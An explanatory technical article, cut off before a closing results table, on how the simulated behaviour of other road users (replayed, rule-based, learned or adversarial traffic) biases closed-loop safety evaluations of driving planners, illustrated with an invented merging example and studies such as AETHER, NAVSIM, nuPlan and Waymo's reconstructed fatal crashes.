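# How the behaviour of simulated other agents biases safety evaluations of learned policies

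## Why the other agents are part of the measurement

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each possible action, to every situation. Engineers fit a learned policy to examples or let it improve by trial and error, rather than writing it by hand. The planner that chooses a self-driving car's path and speed can be a learned policy, and so can a language model that handles a shop's refunds. Developers test these systems in simulation before release because a simulated crash hurts nobody and a computer can repeat the test thousands of times. Many simulations include other actors, such as drivers and pedestrians, fellow players in a game, or a customer with a complaint. Somebody has to decide how these actors behave, and that decision changes the result. For example, the same planner may never crash among drivers who always give way but crash often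 among drivers who never do.

Engineers generally define a safety property over a system and its environment together, as Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their example is the requirement that a test vehicle shall not collide with pedestrians. This requirement involves the pedestrians as well as the vehicle, so a test has to cover both together. In research on games, *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) constructs each test scenario from a physical environment and a "background population", a set of co-players whom the tested agents never met in training. The same environment with a different background population therefore counts as a different scenario.

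The *policy under test* is the learned system whose safety is being evaluated. In driving, it controls the *ego* vehicle. All other simulated actors are *background agents*. *Measured safety* is the failure rate or safety score a test produces, as distinct from the failure rate in real use.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

The simplest way to test a planner is an open-loop test, which needs no model of other people. The planner receives a recorded scene and proposes a path, and it scores well if that path is close to the one the human driver took. The next scene also comes from the recording, whatever the planner proposed. In a closed-loop test, the ego vehicle moves according to the proposal, and the next scene shows the consequences.

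Open-loop and closed-loop scores can differ widely. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) lists both for planners tested on nuPlan, a benchmark that draws on about 1,300 hours of expert driving. Its closed-loop runs last 15 seconds, with ten updates a second. The closed-loop score combines progress, time to collision and comfort, and drops to zero for any run in which the ego leaves the drivable area or has an *at-fault collision*, one that the benchmark's rule attributes to the policy under test. A learned planner called PDM-Open scores 86 out of 100 in open loop but only 50 to 55 in closed loop. PDM-Closed, a related rule-based planner, scores 42 in open loop and 93 in closed loop. Imitating a human from one recorded moment to the next is evidently a different skill from driving, where small errors accumulate and carry the car into situations that its training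 examples never contained.

In a closed-loop test, unlike an open-loop one, the ego vehicle can leave the recorded path. Once it does, the recording no longer shows what the other drivers would have done.

### Four kinds of background agent

The simplest approach is to ignore the difficulty and use *log replay*, in which background agents repeat movements recorded from real traffic, whatever the ego does. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose it for *DriveE2E*, a closed-loop benchmark of 800 real traffic scenes at 15 intersections in Beijing. They argue that simulating reactions for every agent in such crowded scenes would make large-scale testing impractical, and that the available models of reactive drivers can behave unstably in dense intersections.

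The alternatives are all *reactive*, meaning that the background agents' behaviour depends on what the ego does. *Rule-based agents* follow hand-written equations. The most common set, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead of it in its lane. According to Hagedorn and colleagues, an IDM car in nuPlan ignores vehicles in adjacent lanes, so it doesn't respond when a neighbour tries to change lanes and may brake too hard if the neighbour merges anyway. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) found that popular traffic simulators still typically rely on simple rules or on replay. The testbed in *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. Each car keeps to its recorded path and speed until something blocks it, and then the IDM takes over the braking.

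*Learned agents* follow a model trained on recordings or by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. SMART, which Hagedorn and colleagues put into nuPlan, has a vocabulary of 1,024 short fragments of motion and predicts each vehicle's next fragment, much as a language model predicts the next word.

An optimiser searches for *adversarial agents* by varying the agents' movements until the policy under test fails. Corso and colleagues call these variations disturbances and assign each sequence of disturbances a likelihood in the real environment. Experts can set this likelihood, or a model can learn it from data. Some searches ignore the likelihood and accept any failure, while others look for the most probable failure.

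The same choices arise when the system under test is a chatbot. A fixed script of questions is like log replay, because the next question doesn't depend on the chatbot's answer. A *simulated user*, a language model told to play the human, reacts to each answer.

### Bias, and what it does to a ranking

Write F(π, b) for the probability that policy π fails in one run of the test when the background agents behave as b. Write b* for the way real people behave. What matters to the public is F(π, b*); what the test delivers is F(π, b). The bias is the difference:

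bias(π, b) = F(π, b) − F(π, b*)

A negative bias *inflates* measured safety, meaning that the policy looks safer than it would be among real people, and a positive bias *deflates* it. In traffic research, b* is usually a *naturalistic distribution*, which describes how often each behaviour occurs on real roads, as estimated from recordings. This reference point is therefore an estimate, and it is unreliable for behaviour that the recordings seldom contain.

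Many tests serve only to pick the better of two policies, A and B. For that purpose some bias does no harm, as one line of algebra shows:

F(A, b) − F(B, b) = [F(A, b*) − F(B, b*)] + [bias(A, b) − bias(B, b)]

If the simulation adds the same error to both policies' scores, the errors cancel and the ranking is correct, however wrong the scores are. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) makes the general point that a learned simulator's ranking depends on the difference between the two errors. The ranking reverses when that difference favours the worse policy by more than the real gap between the policies.

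A simulation may plausibly bias the safety estimates of two policies equally if they drive alike, because they meet the background agents in the same situations. Policies with different habits meet them in different situations, so the biases may differ. An aggressive policy relies on other drivers to yield, while a timid one relies on the drivers behind it to stop. A simulation can easily get one of these reactions right and the other wrong.

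### An invented example: a thousand merges

The numbers in this example are made up. Policies A and B each perform 1,000 merges onto a busy road. A cuts into a short gap in 100 of its merges, and it crashes if the driver behind does not yield. B always waits for a long gap. Real drivers yield to A 90% of the time, and they brake for a car that is waiting in front of them. Among real drivers, A therefore crashes 10 times and B never does.

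When the background agents always yield, A never crashes. Its measured failure rate is biased by −0.010, which is its entire true failure rate, so the two policies tie at zero. If the benchmark also rewards progress, A will score higher than B because it merges sooner. When the agents never yield, A crashes 100 times, ten times as often as its true failure rate predicts. B's result is correct in both tests because B never relies on another driver to yield.

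Replay can also distort B's result. A replayed car may be behind the ego on the slip road, and in the recording its driver was following a human who merged without stopping. When B stops, the replayed car cannot brake in response and hits B from behind. If this happens in 30 of the 1,000 merges, B's failure rate rises from 0 to 0.03, three times A's true rate, even though B did nothing wrong by ordinary driving standards. Some benchmarks use a rule about fault to exclude such collisions.

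The number of times A crashes under replay depends on the recordings. If no recorded driver made room at the short gaps, A crashes 100 times and B still looks safer. But the ego replaces a human who drove through the same scene, and that human may have squeezed into the same gap that A chooses. In that case, the driver behind already brakes in the recording. If this happened in 95 of the 100 cases, A crashes 5 times and B 30 times, so the more dangerous policy looks safer.

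| How the other drivers behave | Crashes of A | Crashes of B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in reality: 90% yield to A, all brake for B | 10 | 0 | B |
| Always yield, brake for B | 0 | 0 | neither |
| Never yield, brake for B | 100 | 0 | B |
| Replay, no recorded driver made room | 100 | 30 | B |
| Replay, recorded drivers made room in 95 of 100 gaps | 5 | 30 | A |

Running more simulations would not correct this bias. A count with an expected value of ten typically varies by about three in either direction by chance, and over a million merges that variation would be tiny relative to the count. But if the simulated drivers always yield, the count would still be zero, and the larger sample would only make that result look more certain.

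### How far a small error in behaviour can carry

A natural defence of a simulation is that its agents behave almost like real ones at every moment, and we can calculate how much that guarantees. The usual measure of this closeness is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. If real drivers in some situation brake with probability 0.300 and otherwise carry on, and simulated drivers brake with probability 0.301, the total variation is 0.001.

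Suppose that a run has H steps and that, at each step and in every situation that can arise, the other agents' simulated and real behaviour differ by at most ε in total variation. Suppose also that the policy, the starting scenes and the physics of the vehicles are the same in simulation and in reality. The argument below follows the proof in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024), which tracks how much two distributions overlap.

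Two distributions at distance ε have a share 1 − ε of their probability in common. One can therefore imagine drawing the real and the simulated behaviour together, in such a way that they coincide with probability at least 1 − ε. While they coincide, the policy faces the same scene in both worlds and does the same thing (if it acts partly at random, give it the same random numbers). The two runs thus stay identical for one step with probability at least 1 − ε, for two steps with probability at least (1 − ε)², and to the end with probability at least (1 − ε)^H. Identical runs end identically. Only runs that have come apart can include a crash in one world and none in the other, so

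|F(π, b) − F(π, b*)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ Hε

A 15-second nuPlan run at ten steps a second has H = 150 steps. Even with an extremely accurate model of human drivers, with ε = 0.001, the failure rate could be off by up to 0.15 under the simpler bound Hε, or 0.139 under the sharper one.

A better proof cannot strengthen the guarantee, because Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches their limit exactly. In a traffic version of that example, the other drivers never do anything fatal in one world, while in a second world they do so with probability ε at each step. After 150 steps the failure rates are 0 and 0.139. If the simulation matches the first world and real traffic matches the second, the test misses every failure.

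Real crash rates are much smaller than this margin. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, simulated overtaking manoeuvres of up to 20 seconds in which the other cars followed a naturalistic distribution. Depending on the vehicle under test, they needed between 70 and 157 million runs to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, which implies a rate of roughly one in a million or less. For the bound to exclude an error of one in a million over those 200 steps, ε would have to be at most five in a billion, and nobody can measure human behaviour that precisely.

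The bound is a worst case. Most errors in behaviour are harmless, and a simulated car that hangs back a metre too far rarely changes who crashes. The size of ε alone therefore does not prove a test right or wrong, because the result also depends on where the errors occur. In the merging example, suppose that each merge lasts 150 steps and that the agents that always yield match real drivers except at one step in each of A's 100 cut-ins, where they yield with certainty instead of 90% of the time. The average total variation over all 150,000 steps is then 100 × 0.1 / 150,000, or about 0.00007. The agents are almost perfect by that measure, yet the test shows none of A's crashes.

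The same calculation explains why the bias depends on the policy as well as the agents. In the proof of a closely related bound, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) expresses the gap between the real and simulated results as the expected sum of the one-step errors along the path the policy takes. For A, that sum is 150 × 0.00007, or about 0.01, which equals its bias. B never reaches the situation in which the agents are wrong, so its sum is zero.

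Checking simulated drivers against ordinary traffic can therefore miss important errors. An unusual policy creates situations that human drivers rarely create, and a low average error on recordings does not show that the simulated drivers react realistically in those situations. Rahmani and colleagues consider this a fundamental challenge for learned simulators, because most training data are purely observational and do not determine how people would have reacted if the ego vehicle had acted differently.

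### Three questions a test may answer

People use simulations to find out how often a policy will fail in real use, which of two policies is safer, or whether a given failure is possible. Each question places different requirements on the background agents.

Estimating how often a policy fails requires the most realistic simulated agents. Corso and colleagues define the failure probability as an average over a model of what the environment does, so any error in that model's frequencies carries over into the estimate. The agents must do rare things as rarely as real people do, especially in the situations the policy leads them into. In the merging example, every simulation gets A's failure rate wrong.

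Much cruder agents can be good enough for choosing between policies, provided that the errors are similar for both. Robotics researchers have begun to score simulators separately on whether they rank policies correctly. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) counts the comparisons in which simulation and real trials favour the same one of two policies, and treats the error in absolute success rates as secondary. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) also weights each wrong ordering by the real gap between the two policies, so swapping two nearly equal policies has little effect on the score. A good score on such measures is evidence about policies like those compared. If those policies all drove cautiously, it is weak evidence of how the simulator would rank an aggressive one.

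Adversarial agents are the natural tool for showing that a failure is possible, since frequencies do not matter for that purpose. The behaviour that causes the failure must still be something a real person might do. Agents that refuse to yield meet this condition in the merging example, since one real driver in ten also refuses. A replayed car that drives into a stationary vehicle in full view rarely or never meets it. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that none exist, because it may have missed the situations where they occur. Even a successful search can be narrow, since such methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

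A count of the failures found does not measure risk. Rahmani and colleagues insist on this distinction and ask for statistical methods that tie staged scenarios to their real frequencies. Importance weights can do this by correcting for how rarely each staged behaviour occurs on the road. Without such a correction, the 100 crashes among drivers who never yield prove that A's manoeuvre can end in a collision, but they overstate its accident rate tenfold.

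## Replayed traffic: collisions with cars that cannot brake

Suppose a tested car and the car behind it both travel at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), 20 metres apart. The tested car slows to 10 m/s, perhaps as a precaution near a parked van. The human who drove this stretch in the recording kept to 15 m/s, so the replayed car behind does too. The gap shrinks by 5 metres every second, and after four seconds the replayed car hits the tested one. If the tested car instead slows gradually, at 1 m/s², the collision comes after 6.5 seconds.

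A human driver behind would need to brake only lightly. Matching the lower speed within 20 metres takes a deceleration of 5²/(2 × 20), or about 0.6 m/s², which rises to about 0.8 m/s² if the driver needs a second to react. In the car-following equation that Li and colleagues use, comfortable braking is 3 m/s².

If the tested car falls behind the recorded human's position by more than the gap to the following car, the replayed follower hits it from behind. A policy that just drives more slowly than the recorded human can have many such collisions, so replay makes it look less safe than it is.

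Replay can also inflate measured safety, as it did for policy A in the merging example when the recorded drivers had made room. If a driver in the next lane slowed from 15 to 10 m/s to let the recorded human in, the replayed car slows at the same moment, whether or not the tested car signals or moves towards the lane. Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, warn that a model trained among replayed cars can learn to wait for this guaranteed gap without ever learning to negotiate for one.

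### The same cars, first replayed and then able to brake

Li and colleagues measured both errors by running the same scenes twice. Their testbed, AETHER, turns recorded drives into three-dimensional scenes and renders new camera images and laser-scanner readings as the tested car moves. They tested four published driving models that plan a path directly from this sensor data. Each model drove 55 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. It drove each scene three times, once from the recorded start and twice with small random changes to the starting position, heading and speed. Each run lasted up to 12 seconds, and the model made a new plan every quarter of a second.

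Every start had one run with replayed vehicles and one in which the same vehicles could brake for an obstacle in their path. Four replay runs failed for technical reasons, which left 656 pairs. Pedestrians repeated their recorded movements in both versions, so the comparison concerns vehicles only. The table gives the number of runs with each kind of collision.

| Driving model | At fault, replay | At fault, reactive | Not at fault, replay | Not at fault, reactive |
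|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 28 | 32 | 50 | 1 |
| UniAD | 26 | 29 | 52 | 0 |
| GaussianFusion | 24 | 32 | 58 | 8 |
| VAD | 35 | 46 | 35 | 0 |
| All | 113 | 139 | 195 | 9 |

The large effect is on collisions for which the tested car was not at fault, which fell from 195 to 9, or by 28 percentage points (95% interval 20 to 38). Under replay, 98% of them were rear-end collisions. Abrupt braking explains few of these, since the tested car had braked harder than 4 m/s² during the preceding two seconds in only 6% of them. It was standing still in 10%. Most were like the opening example. In one UniAD run, the tested car drives more slowly than the recorded human, and the replayed follower hits it after 5.75 seconds. In the paired run, the follower brakes and the run reaches the time limit without a collision.

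The figure of 9 is also inaccurate, because the reactive vehicles respond without delay, can brake at 9 m/s² when the gap has nearly closed, and are never distracted. Li and colleagues did not compare them with real drivers. But the following car usually has to brake so little to avoid this kind of collision that the true number is probably much closer to 9 than to 195.

In their abstract, Li and colleagues also write that replay under-counts the collisions that the tested car causes. The evidence for this is much weaker. At-fault collisions rose from 113 to 139 over 656 pairs, a difference of 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 10. The count rose for all four models, but these results are not independent because the models all drove the same 55 scenes. Each model's own interval also includes zero. In the body of the paper, Li and colleagues describe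 the change as not significant.

The reactive version also adds up to six vehicles when fewer than five are moving near the tested car. This gives the planner more to hit, so even a real rise in at-fault collisions might come partly from denser traffic.

The four models ranked the same in replayed and reactive traffic, although neighbouring models were too close to separate. The ranking uses a driving score that drops to zero after an at-fault collision and ignores other collisions, so most of the replay errors do not affect it. If at-fault and other collisions are added together, VAD has the fewest under replay (70, against 78 to 82 for the other three models) and the most in reactive traffic (46, against 29 to 40). A run with both kinds of collision counts twice. The gap under replay is small enough to be chance, but a reader who saw only the replay total would not have learned that VAD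 causes the most collisions.

### Fewer cars or different cars?

In a second experiment, on 20 of the scenes, Li and colleagues replaced the recorded vehicles with three IDM cars with a target speed of 10 m/s. In 52% of UniAD's runs and 45% of TransFuser's, this changed whether a collision occurred. Repeating the unchanged test changes only 5% to 6% of outcomes. UniAD's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.44 to 0.59.

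This is a large inflation, but the experiment cannot show what caused it, because the planner had fewer cars to hit and those cars also behaved differently. Li and colleagues therefore treat the result as a bound on the effect of the traffic model. Separating the two causes would require replaying only three of the recorded cars, or keeping all of them in their places and giving them IDM behaviour.

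Yu and colleagues tested a milder change in the number of road users. They deleted everyone in their replayed Beijing intersections who never appeared in the cameras of a car driving the recorded route, and left the others' movements unchanged. The driving score, out of 100, rose by 3.6 points for VAD and by less than one point for two other models, and fell by about 2 points for a fourth. The four models ranked in the same order as before. Hidden road users probably matter less than visible ones, so this result is weak evidence about what happens when a simulation removes nearly all the traffic.

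### Who is at fault

Both versions of the AETHER test depend on a rule that decides which collisions count against the planner. Li and colleagues blame the tested car for every collision except when it is stationary (slower than 0.1 m/s) or when a faster vehicle hits it from behind. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark with replayed traffic, instead lists the collisions that count. According to *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* by Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, the tested car is at fault if it hits something stationary, if its front hits anything, or if something hits its side while the car is in an intersection or across several lanes.

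These rules remove the typical replay collision, in which a follower fails to brake, but the at-fault count under replay still includes some other collisions that are artifacts of the simulation. For example, if the tested car enters a junction one second later than the recorded human did, a replayed car on the crossing road may hit its side. A real driver might have slowed down for a car already in the junction, but both rules count the tested car as at fault.

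The rules can also leave out collisions caused by the tested policy's dangerous driving. In the invented merging example, policy A cut into short gaps and relied on the driver behind to yield. When drivers do not yield and run into the back of A, neither rule counts the collisions, even if there are 100 of them, because each time a faster vehicle has hit the tested car from behind.

A fault rule thus prevents a slow policy from being wrongly blamed, but it also exempts a policy that forces other drivers to brake. Reporting at-fault and exempt collisions separately, as Li and colleagues do, at least leaves this second problem visible. Recording whether the tested car had changed lanes shortly before a rear-end collision would also help.

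### Why researchers still use replay

Yu and colleagues chose replay for their benchmark, DriveE2E, because the replayed movements are real, every policy meets exactly the same traffic, and anyone can repeat the test. They also wanted to avoid the cost and instability of reactive agents. They concede that replay makes interactions less realistic and plan to add IDM or learned agents.

In one failure that Yu and colleagues illustrate, VAD accelerates too slowly while driving straight through an intersection and collides with a car behind it. In another, it hesitates while competing for a lane, and a car approaching from the right rear hits it. Yu and colleagues attribute these collisions to VAD's slowness and excessive caution. That may be fair, since hesitating in moving traffic is a fault, but the other cars could not brake. The benchmark counts a route as a success only if it has no collisions.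 VAD succeeded on 35% of the routes and UniAD, the best model, on 47%. An unknown share of the failures may be crashes that an ordinary driver in the car behind would have prevented.

Yadav and Meisen's model predicts a path for the tested car and then follows it. They train the model among learned reactive agents but test it only among replayed ones. They defend this choice by arguing that if a learned model also controlled the test traffic, its mistakes would affect the score, and nobody could tell how much of a result was due to the policy.

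The argument is right about reproducibility, but replay is also a traffic model, in which other road users never respond to the car being tested. Its errors cancel out in a comparison only if the policies depart from the recordings in similar ways, and cautious and assertive policies depart from them in different ways.

This difficulty affects Yadav and Meisen's own comparison of training methods. They trained versions of the model among replayed cars, among reactive cars and among a mixture of both. With one new plan per second, the collision rates over six seconds were 2.24%, 2.10% and 2.00%, respectively. With two plans per second, they were 3.08%, 3.35% and 3.10%, so the version trained among reactive cars was slightly the worst. Yadav and Meisen suspect that the learned agents become passive over longer runs, while replayed cars stay assertive and force the model to be assertive too.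 But every test used replayed cars, so the version trained among them may have had an advantage because it trained under the same conditions. The differences are also small compared with the variation between repeated runs. Only a test among reactive cars, or on a road, could show which version drives most safely among people who respond to it.

Another approach is to keep replay but limit the harm by keeping simulations short. In NAVSIM, according to Dauner and colleagues, the planner receives recorded sensor data once and proposes a path, which the simulator follows for four seconds without replanning. A car that drives 3 m/s slower than the recorded human falls 12 metres behind in those four seconds. It would fall 36 metres behind in one of AETHER's 12-second runs and 45 metres behind in a 15-second nuPlan run. A replayed follower 20 metres back would therefore hit it in both of the longer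 tests but not in NAVSIM. NAVSIM's scoring also ignores vehicles behind the tested car when it checks for near misses.

The planner commits to one path for the short run, so the test cannot show whether it would correct its own errors or respond when another driver does something unexpected. Four seconds is also long enough for the collision in the opening example to happen, if the tested car drops to the lower speed at once.

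Replay gives the recorded human driver an advantage over the policies being tested. The surrounding drivers were reacting to that human when they were recorded, so the replayed traffic fits the human's driving. A policy that drives equally well but differently lacks this fit and can look less safe for that reason alone. In NAVSIM's selected training scenes, the recorded humans have no at-fault collisions and score 94.9 out of 100, partly because the benchmark leaves out scenes in which the human scores below 80. Annotation errors often cause these low scores.

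### The same behaviour, drawn differently

The appearance of other cars also matters when a policy works from camera images. A recording shows each vehicle from only a few directions, so a simulator has to estimate the missing views once the tested car leaves the recorded path. Li and colleagues therefore marked the moments at which the simulated images were still reliable, judging by how well a driving model could detect objects in them. In reactive traffic, only 64% of at-fault collisions happened at such moments, and for VAD the share was 51%. In the other cases, a bad image may have contributed to the crash.

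In *RECAST*, Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect. They took nine recorded scenes and removed all moving vehicles but one from each. That vehicle cut in front of the tested car, approached it head-on, or stood still facing it. Each movement had two settings of distance and speed, for a total of 54 runs of 16 seconds. The planner, the other car's programmed movement and the background stayed the same, and only the picture of the other car changed.

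In the standard version, the simulator built the car from the recorded images, so surfaces that the cameras had not captured were missing or distorted. The planner avoided a collision in 12 of the 54 runs. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the car with a complete model generated from a single recorded image, the planner avoided a collision in 34 of the 54, an increase of 41 percentage points (95% interval 26 to 56). With two other methods of generating a complete car, it avoided a collision in 30 and 33 runs, so most of the gain seems to come from having a complete car rather than from the details of one method.

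The experiment included no runs on real camera images, so it does not establish which figure is closest to the truth. But real cars do not have missing sides, so the damaged version very probably understated safety. The scenes were also chosen to expose unfamiliar views, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary traffic.

Simulations that improve on replayed behaviour by letting other cars move freely may have worse images. Replayed cars are seen from close to the recorded viewpoints as long as the tested car stays near the recorded path, but cars that move freely show sides that the cameras never captured. AETHER limits this problem by keeping the recorded cars on their recorded paths and changing only their speed.

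### Waymo's reconstructed fatal crashes

Ordinary recordings contain almost no crashes. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar method to 72 fatal crashes that happened between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo runs a driverless taxi service. The researchers, all at Waymo, reconstructed the crashes and then replaced one human driver at a time with the company's driving software.

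In 52 simulations, the software replaced the *initiator*, the road user whose unexpected manoeuvre led to the crash. In the other 39, it replaced the *responder*, who had to react. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), an article for general readers, describes the software in both roles in one crash, in which a human driver sped through a red light. As the initiator, the software keeps to the speed limit and stops at the light. As the responder, it approaches on green, predicts that the speeding car will not stop, and slows down until that car has passed.

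The software avoided every crash as the initiator. As the responder, it avoided 82% (32 of 39) and made another 10% (4) less severe. The remaining 8% (3) ended much as they had in reality, with another vehicle hitting the Waymo car from behind while the Waymo car was stopped or moving at constant speed.

The perfect result for initiators is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the sample contains only crashes that human errors had started. Software that obeys traffic lights and speed limits will not repeat many of those errors, and the sample leaves out crashes that only software would cause. Scanlon and colleagues point out that the sample may not represent the crashes of a widely deployed system and that the results are not a full estimate of its safety. The study also compares the software with the people who crashed, some of whom may have been drunk or distracted, rather than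 with an attentive driver.

When the Waymo car is the responder, the result depends more on the other driver. Scanlon and colleagues worked out the vehicles' movements before impact from police reports and aligned the paths so that a similar conflict would arise in the simulation. Without this alignment, a Waymo car that reached the junction two seconds late would miss the speeding driver by luck and get credit for avoiding the crash. If the other driver then keeps to the reconstructed course, as in a replay, that driver cannot brake at the last moment when the Waymo car does something new. This would usually count against Waymo, but it could also count in its favour, for instance if a real driver would have swerved into the space where the Waymo car had slowed down. Each simulation has a single outcome, so the 82% has no margin for errors in the reconstruction or variation in the software.

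The three rear-end crashes resemble the replay collisions in AETHER, where the follower failed to brake because the simulation did not allow it. In these three cases, however, a real driver had failed to brake for a real car in a fatal crash. A simulation in which every follower brakes perfectly would have removed these crashes and overstated what the software can do.

On public roads the other drivers are real, so they don't have to be simulated, but fatal crashes are so rare that evidence accumulates slowly. In 2019, Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles without a collision that carried at least a 10% risk of serious injury. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that human drivers would also have had few such collisions over that distance. Nearly 36,000 people a year died on American roads over roughly 3.3 trillion miles of driving, or about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, one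 would expect 0.07 deaths in 6.1 million miles. Even over 100 million miles, a fleet no safer than average would have about a one-in-three chance of no deaths. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that it would take more than 10 billion miles to make statistically significant claims about fatal crashes.

Minor collisions are much more frequent, so road data can show far sooner whether Waymo's cars have fewer of them than human drivers in the same area. They can also show whether other drivers rear-end these cars unusually often, which replay cannot establish. But a crash rate per mile cannot confirm the 82% figure, which is the share of crashes avoided after another driver had already created a deadly situation. The rate per mile also depends on how often the car gets into such situations, so a car that is mediocre in emergencies could still have a low rate if it seldom met any.

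## Rule-based traffic: driving planners retested among more lifelike cars

If replayed cars cause false collisions because they cannot brake, one remedy is to simulate cars that can. The nuPlan benchmark has one closed-loop mode that replays logged traffic and another in which cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) but pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recorded movements. Papers such as *Shift & Drift* (2026) and *GRID-Planner* (2026) still report a separate score for each mode.

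IDM cars only roughly imitate human drivers. In October 2025, Hagedorn and colleagues replaced them with a learned traffic model and retested the planners in the same scenes. A month later, another group did so with a different learned model. The two groups agree that IDM traffic distorts the scores but disagree about which planners it favours.

### How nuPlan scores a drive

Each 15-second nuPlan scene starts from a recording made in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh or Singapore. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, give the score for one scene as

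score = penalties × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 4 × speed limit + 2 × comfort) / 16

Every term lies between 0 and 1, and researchers usually multiply the result by 100. The penalties reduce the score to zero if the planner has an at-fault collision with a road user, leaves the drivable area, drives more than 6 metres against the traffic, or covers less than 20% of the recorded human's distance. The time-to-collision term is 0 if the planner is ever less than 0.95 seconds from a collision, assuming everyone keeps their speed and direction, and 1 otherwise. Progress is the distance the planner covers as a share of the human's.

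A planner that makes no mistakes but covers only 80% of the human's distance gets 15/16, or 94 points. One near miss would reduce this to 63, and an at-fault crash to 0. A three-point fall in a planner's average could come from three more crashes per 100 scenes, ten more near misses per 100 scenes, or a tenth less distance in every scene. The total therefore reflects progress as well as safety.

### The equation that moves the cars

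The IDM calculates a car's acceleration from its own speed v, the gap s to the car ahead, and the speed Δv at which it is closing that gap:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v₀ is the speed the car would choose on an empty road, and s\* is the gap it aims to keep, made up of a minimum distance s₀, the distance the car covers in a time T, and an extra margin when it is catching up. The maximum acceleration is a, the car's preferred braking rate is b, and δ controls how early it stops accelerating as it nears v₀. Dauner and colleagues report that nuPlan's IDM planner sets s₀ to 1 m, T to 1.5 s, a to 1 m/s², b to 3 m/s² and δ to 4.

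Suppose a car with these settings travels at 10 m/s where the limit is 15 m/s, 40 metres behind another car moving at the same speed. Then s\* = 1 + 15 + 0 = 16 m, and the acceleration is 1 − (10/15)⁴ − (16/40)² = 1 − 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.64 m/s². After one simulation step of 0.1 seconds, the car is moving at 10.06 m/s.

Meanwhile a car in the next lane, travelling at 7 m/s, signals and drifts towards the gap. The IDM car keeps accelerating into the space that the merging car needs, because s and Δv refer only to the leader in its own lane. Once the merging car counts as the new leader, 8 metres ahead, Δv jumps to 3 m/s and s\* to 24.7 m. The acceleration is now 1 − 0.20 − (24.7/8)², or about −8.7 m/s², which is emergency braking. Matching the merging car's speed before the gap closes would take braking of only 3²/(2 × 8), or about 0.6 m/s², but the IDM car brakes much harder because its target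 gap is nearly 25 metres.

This behaviour can bias a test in either direction. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a human driver may edge towards the next lane to make the car behind give way. An IDM car doesn't respond to that, so a planner that edges over and waits for a response looks worse than it would among people. But if a planner forces its way in, the IDM car brakes at once and as hard as necessary. Policy A in the invented merging example would benefit from this because it relies on others to yield.

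*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) also found that IDM cars regularly block the road. PlanTF, a planner trained to imitate human drivers, causes slightly fewer collisions among IDM cars than under replay, with its collision score rising from 94 to 95. But its progress score falls from 91 to 77, and its total score drops from 85 to 76, so it looks much worse in the reactive test.

### Two planners with a close fit to the benchmark

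When driving among IDM cars, PDM-Closed, CaRL and a close relative of PDM-Closed share the top score of 93. PDM-Closed and CaRL have both had ample opportunity to fit nuPlan's peculiarities.

The rule-based planner PDM-Closed cannot change lanes. At each step, it drafts 15 plans by running the IDM with each of five target speeds at each of three positions across its lane. It simulates each plan for four seconds, scores the results with a formula nearly identical to nuPlan's, and follows the best plan. If even that plan leads to a collision within two seconds, the planner makes an emergency stop.

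CaRL was trained with reinforcement learning, with half of its training runs among replayed cars and half among IDM cars. It could therefore learn by trial and error what it could do around those cars without being penalised. Its scores in Hagedorn and colleagues' comparison match those of a version whose reward Jaeger and colleagues built from the weights in nuPlan's formula. Jaeger and colleagues recommend that reward only for getting the highest possible nuPlan score.

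### The same scenes with SMART traffic

Hagedorn and colleagues used a learned model called SMART, which predicts each vehicle's next fragment of motion. They trained it on 150,000 nuPlan scenes to predict the fragments that best matched what real drivers did next. During training they sometimes replaced the right fragment with a similar one, so that the model would also learn to continue from slightly wrong positions.

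In the test, SMART uses the last second of the scene, including the tested car's motion, to calculate how likely each fragment is for every other vehicle. The simulator moves each vehicle along its most likely fragment for half a second, and then SMART repeats the calculation. Cars controlled by SMART take account of vehicles in neighbouring lanes and can change lanes, make U-turns or stop at the roadside.

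Choosing the most likely fragment every time makes the test repeatable but removes rare behaviour. If 90% of real drivers would yield in some situation, a well-trained SMART car may yield every time. SMART may therefore make a policy that relies on other drivers yielding look safer than it is, like the traffic that always yields in the merging example.

The main comparison uses Val14, a set of 1,090 scenes of 14 types. A second set, Test14-hard, contains 280 scenes in which PDM-Closed had scored especially badly. The comparison covers thirteen planners, and the results table also includes a replay of the human driver. The table below gives the average change in score when SMART replaces the IDM.

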